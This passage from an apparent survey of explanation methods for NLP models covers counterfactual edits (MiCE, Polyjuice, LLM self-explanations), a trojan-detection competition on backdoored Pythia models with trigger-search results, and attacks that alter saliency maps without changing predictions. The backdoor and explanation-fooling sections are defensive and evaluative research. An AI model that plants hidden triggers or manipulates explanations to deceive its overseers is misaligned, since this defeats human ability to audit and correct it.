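where d measures the change to the input, d′ measures how far the model's output is from y, and λ sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues solved essentially the same problem in 2013 to turn photographs into "ostriches".

*Semantics and explanation* (2020) concludes that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that they seem different because a salary means something to people and a pixel value does not. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two give the same result.

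Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. A classifier that is always right has counterfactuals, since some change to a picture of a 3 would make it a 9, but it has no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified. For a review that says "good movie", changing "good" to "dull" gives a counterfactual, and the new label, negative, is correct. If a typo in "movie" also changes the label to negative, the result is an adversarial example, because the review is still positive.

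This distinction removes a major obstacle for text. An attacker has to change the classifier's label without changing the correct one, which is why so many word swaps in attacks on text classifiers were dubious. Someone explaining a decision is free to change the text's meaning, and a whole-word change is easier to discuss than 150,000 small changes to pixels.

Finding a small edit is still hard, and size matters. Freiesleben points out that an edit larger than necessary shows only one change that is enough to alter the decision. If the edited loan application also changed the applicant's gender, which the model ignores, the applicant would wrongly conclude that gender had affected the decision.

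### Edits by people and by MiCE

People can write counterfactuals by hand, for example by turning a positive review into a negative one with as few changes as possible. *AutoCAD* (2022) describes this as slow and expensive, and notes that annotators tend to make similar edits, which can strengthen misleading patterns in the data or add new ones. A person who edits without running the model also doesn't know whether the edit will change the model's output.

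Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, automated the editing in two stages. The first trains an editor, a version of the language model T5:

1. Compute the gradient of a label's logit for each token's embedding, and hide the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients.
2. Give the editor the remaining text and the label, and train it to fill in the gaps.

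The second stage edits a particular text:

1. Hide some of the tokens that matter most to the classifier, and give the editor the label the researcher wants.
2. Generate 15 versions, and use binary search to find how few tokens can be hidden while still getting that label.
3. If no version works, keep the three with the highest probability of the desired label and continue from those, for up to three rounds.

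The method uses the gradient only to find where to edit. The editor supplies the new words, which avoids relying on inaccurate first-order estimates of token swaps. The edits were also targeted, since each had to change the classifier's prediction to the label it had ranked second.

| Task | Edits that produced the chosen label | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 100% | 17.3% |
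| Newsgroup topics, six labels | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% |

The texts MiCE edited were about as fluent as the originals, and its edits to film reviews were similar in size and fluency to human edits. But changing 17.3% of a 230-word review means changing about 40 words, and a reader cannot tell which of those changes mattered. In one reading question, the writer of a letter promised to meet the recipient at a train station, and the classifier answered that the recipient would travel "by train". MiCE replaced the station with "your home on foot", and the answer changed to "on foot". It also changed "our town is small" to "our house is small". That second change may have been needed to change the answer, or "house" may only have fitted the new sentence better. A researcher could find out by undoing one change at a time.

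### The habits of the generator

An edit that changes the label shows that the model responds to that edit, but the choice of edit may reflect the program or person that wrote it. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on the names of directors, and an editor changes only words such as "good" and "terrible". Those edits will often change the label too, so the explanations will suggest that the classifier responds to opinions. They will miss its reliance on names because the editor never changed a name.

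Tests of different versions of MiCE show how large this effect can be. The versions all explained the same film-review classifier, and each changed its label at least 99.4% of the time.

| Version of the editor | Words changed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 17.3% |
| Hides random tokens instead of important ones | 25.7% |
| T5 without extra training | 36.0% |
| Trained and run without labels | 36.9% |

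The size of the edits depended on the editor, and the weakest one changed about twice as many words as the best. The size of the smallest possible edit would depend only on the review and the classifier, so even 17.3% is only an upper limit on the change the classifier needed.

Polyjuice (2021) depends even less on the model it is used to explain. It is a version of GPT-2 trained to make particular kinds of edit, such as negating a sentence or deleting a phrase. It proposes edits without using the explained model, which can only be used to select among them afterwards. Madsen and colleagues class it as a black-box method that needs an additional model and dataset. *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that training such a generator requires existing pairs of original and edited texts, which many tasks lack. Polyjuice also does not aim for a particular label, so people still have to label its output,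 as *AutoCAD* notes.

Some traces of a generator are easy to spot. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found leftover words such as "BLANK" and "EMPTY" in some of Polyjuice's texts and removed them before people rated the results. A generator's preference for certain words or kinds of edit is much harder to notice, because the text looks normal.

A language model can also be asked to edit the input to its own decision, so that the generator and the explained model are the same. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the edited text has to go to the model in a fresh conversation, because seeing its earlier answer could influence the new one. It found that models usually changed their own answer only by editing far more than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible edit, they often edited too little to change the answer.

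Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on sentence pairs. They measured how often a model's edit changed its own answer. Larger models did much better, with each doubling in size associated with a rise of 12 percentage points. They also measured how many of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence:

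precision = edits on marked words / all edits

When the prompt told a model to name the main reasons for its answer and then edit those parts, its edits were smaller and matched the human evidence better, but they changed its answer less often. The explanations looked more sensible but described the model's behaviour less accurately, so a researcher who measured only agreement with people would have preferred the worse explanations.

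Even a successful edit is limited evidence of self-knowledge. Most people could guess that replacing "wonderful" with "awful" will change a sentiment model's answer, even if they know nothing about the model. A harder test would use decisions that depend on something people would not expect.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know the correct answer and can check an explanation against it, as in the image benchmark where people tried to identify triggers such as a fork. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that did this with text. The organisers trained Pythia language models to produce 100 chosen outputs, each in response to ten different triggers. Competitors received all 100 outputs, the triggers for 20, and full access to the weights. They had to find the triggers for the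 other 80 outputs using at most two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor, or the equivalent.

The competition scored two things. One was how closely the model's output matched the chosen output when it received a competitor's text. The other, recall, compared the competitor's texts with the planted triggers. For an output with a set Y of planted triggers and a set X of guesses,

recall = average over y in Y of [ highest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X ]

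BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, with 1 for a perfect match. A recall of 0.167 can therefore come entirely from common phrases, and doesn't mean that a competitor found 16.7% of the triggers.

| Method | Recall | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal triggers, 2019 search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
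| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | – |

The winning team's version of GCG produced the chosen outputs almost perfectly, but its recall of the planted text was no better than that of random sentences. Most competitors reached output scores close to 1, some with simple searches that used no gradient. Better optimisation had barely helped with finding the planted text.

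The number of possible texts helps explain why. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ of them produced a certain output, about 10¹⁷ texts would still produce it, and only ten of those would be planted. A search based only on the output doesn't favor the planted ones, so the text it finds may reveal little about why the model normally produces that output.

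Maloyan and colleagues tried several objectives meant to distinguish the planted triggers from other texts, but a search that started at a planted trigger could usually find a nearby text with a better score. The organisers made the triggers somewhat more distinctive for the final round, and this still happened, though it took longer.

Training had left some trace, however. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, who also designed evolutionary prompt optimisation, found that a search for one output was much faster if it started from a trigger planted for a different output, even when the two had no visible connection. This helped them produce outputs but did not help them recover triggers.

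Competitors also had more help than someone investigating a suspected trigger in practice, who may not know what output it causes and has no known triggers to learn from. Maloyan and colleagues mention that a skilled saboteur might be able to make a trigger provably undiscoverable under standard cryptographic assumptions, though researchers had shown this only for very simple models.

### Attacks on the explanations themselves

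A saliency map scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. For images, the simplest version uses the size of the gradient at each pixel. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images to change the map without changing the label. Random changes of up to 8/255 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks altered the maps more, even with smaller changes to the images.

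Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. If h(x) is the map for an image and g(x) is the network's output, their attack looks for a nearby image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − chosen map‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term moves the map towards the chosen one, and the second keeps the output the same. Because the map is made from gradients, the attack needs the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a piecewise linear network. The researchers therefore replaced the sharp corners in the network's activation function with smooth curves while they computed the attack. The attack worked on six kinds of map. They attribute the weakness to strong curvature in the network's output, which lets the gradient's direction change sharply over a short distance. Smoothing the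 network made its maps harder to manipulate.

The text versions had to replace words. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) looked for replacements that kept the label and the approximate meaning but changed the ranking of words by importance. It measured the change with rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation fell by more than 20% when the attack replaced fewer than 10% of the words on average. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) lowered the correlation on five datasets and six types of model, and found that the altered texts also affected other models and explanation methods.

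Rank correlation is sensitive in short texts. If the most important and third most important words in a five-word sentence swap ranks, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.6. Some of the change in the explanation may also be justified, since replacing "decent" with "superb" gives the model different evidence and the explanation probably ought to change. A small change to pixels leaves the picture essentially the same, so a very different map is clearly a fault. The text attacks also only moved the explanation away from the original, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues could make the map show whatever they chose.

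### Where the misleading examples come from

Explanations are often meant to help people notice when a model is wrong. Testing this requires cases where the model makes mistakes, and with images an attack can supply as many as the study needs. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, had 320 lay people and 11 experts judge a classifier's labels on ordinary and adversarially altered photographs. Saliency maps helped no more than similar photographs from the training set did.

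Studies with text have mostly relied on mistakes the model makes on its own. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people 50 reviews, each with a model's judgement. The reviews were chosen so that the model was right on 84% of them, so each person saw only eight mistakes. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

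More accurate models make such studies harder. The film review classifier in the MiCE experiments was 95.9% accurate, so a researcher would need about 1,220 labelled reviews to find 50 mistakes. Many of those mistakes would probably be on ambiguous or sarcastic reviews, which people find difficult too. Few may be confident mistakes on clear reviews, where an explanation could help most.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) compared found and constructed text in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, a study of language models rather than explanations. They used pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite order of likelihood, and asked 100 people to choose between the sentences. Some pairs came from a collection of online comments. For others, a program replaced words in a real sentence to lower the probability one model assigned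 to it without lowering the probability the other assigned.

The constructed pairs separated good models from bad ones more clearly than the found pairs did. But when people had to choose between a constructed sentence and the real one it came from, they consistently preferred the real one, even when the strongest models did not. One constructed sentence read "You have to realize is that noise again". In a study of explanations, people might reject the model's answer to such a sentence only because the sentence looks wrong, and researchers would then credit the explanation.
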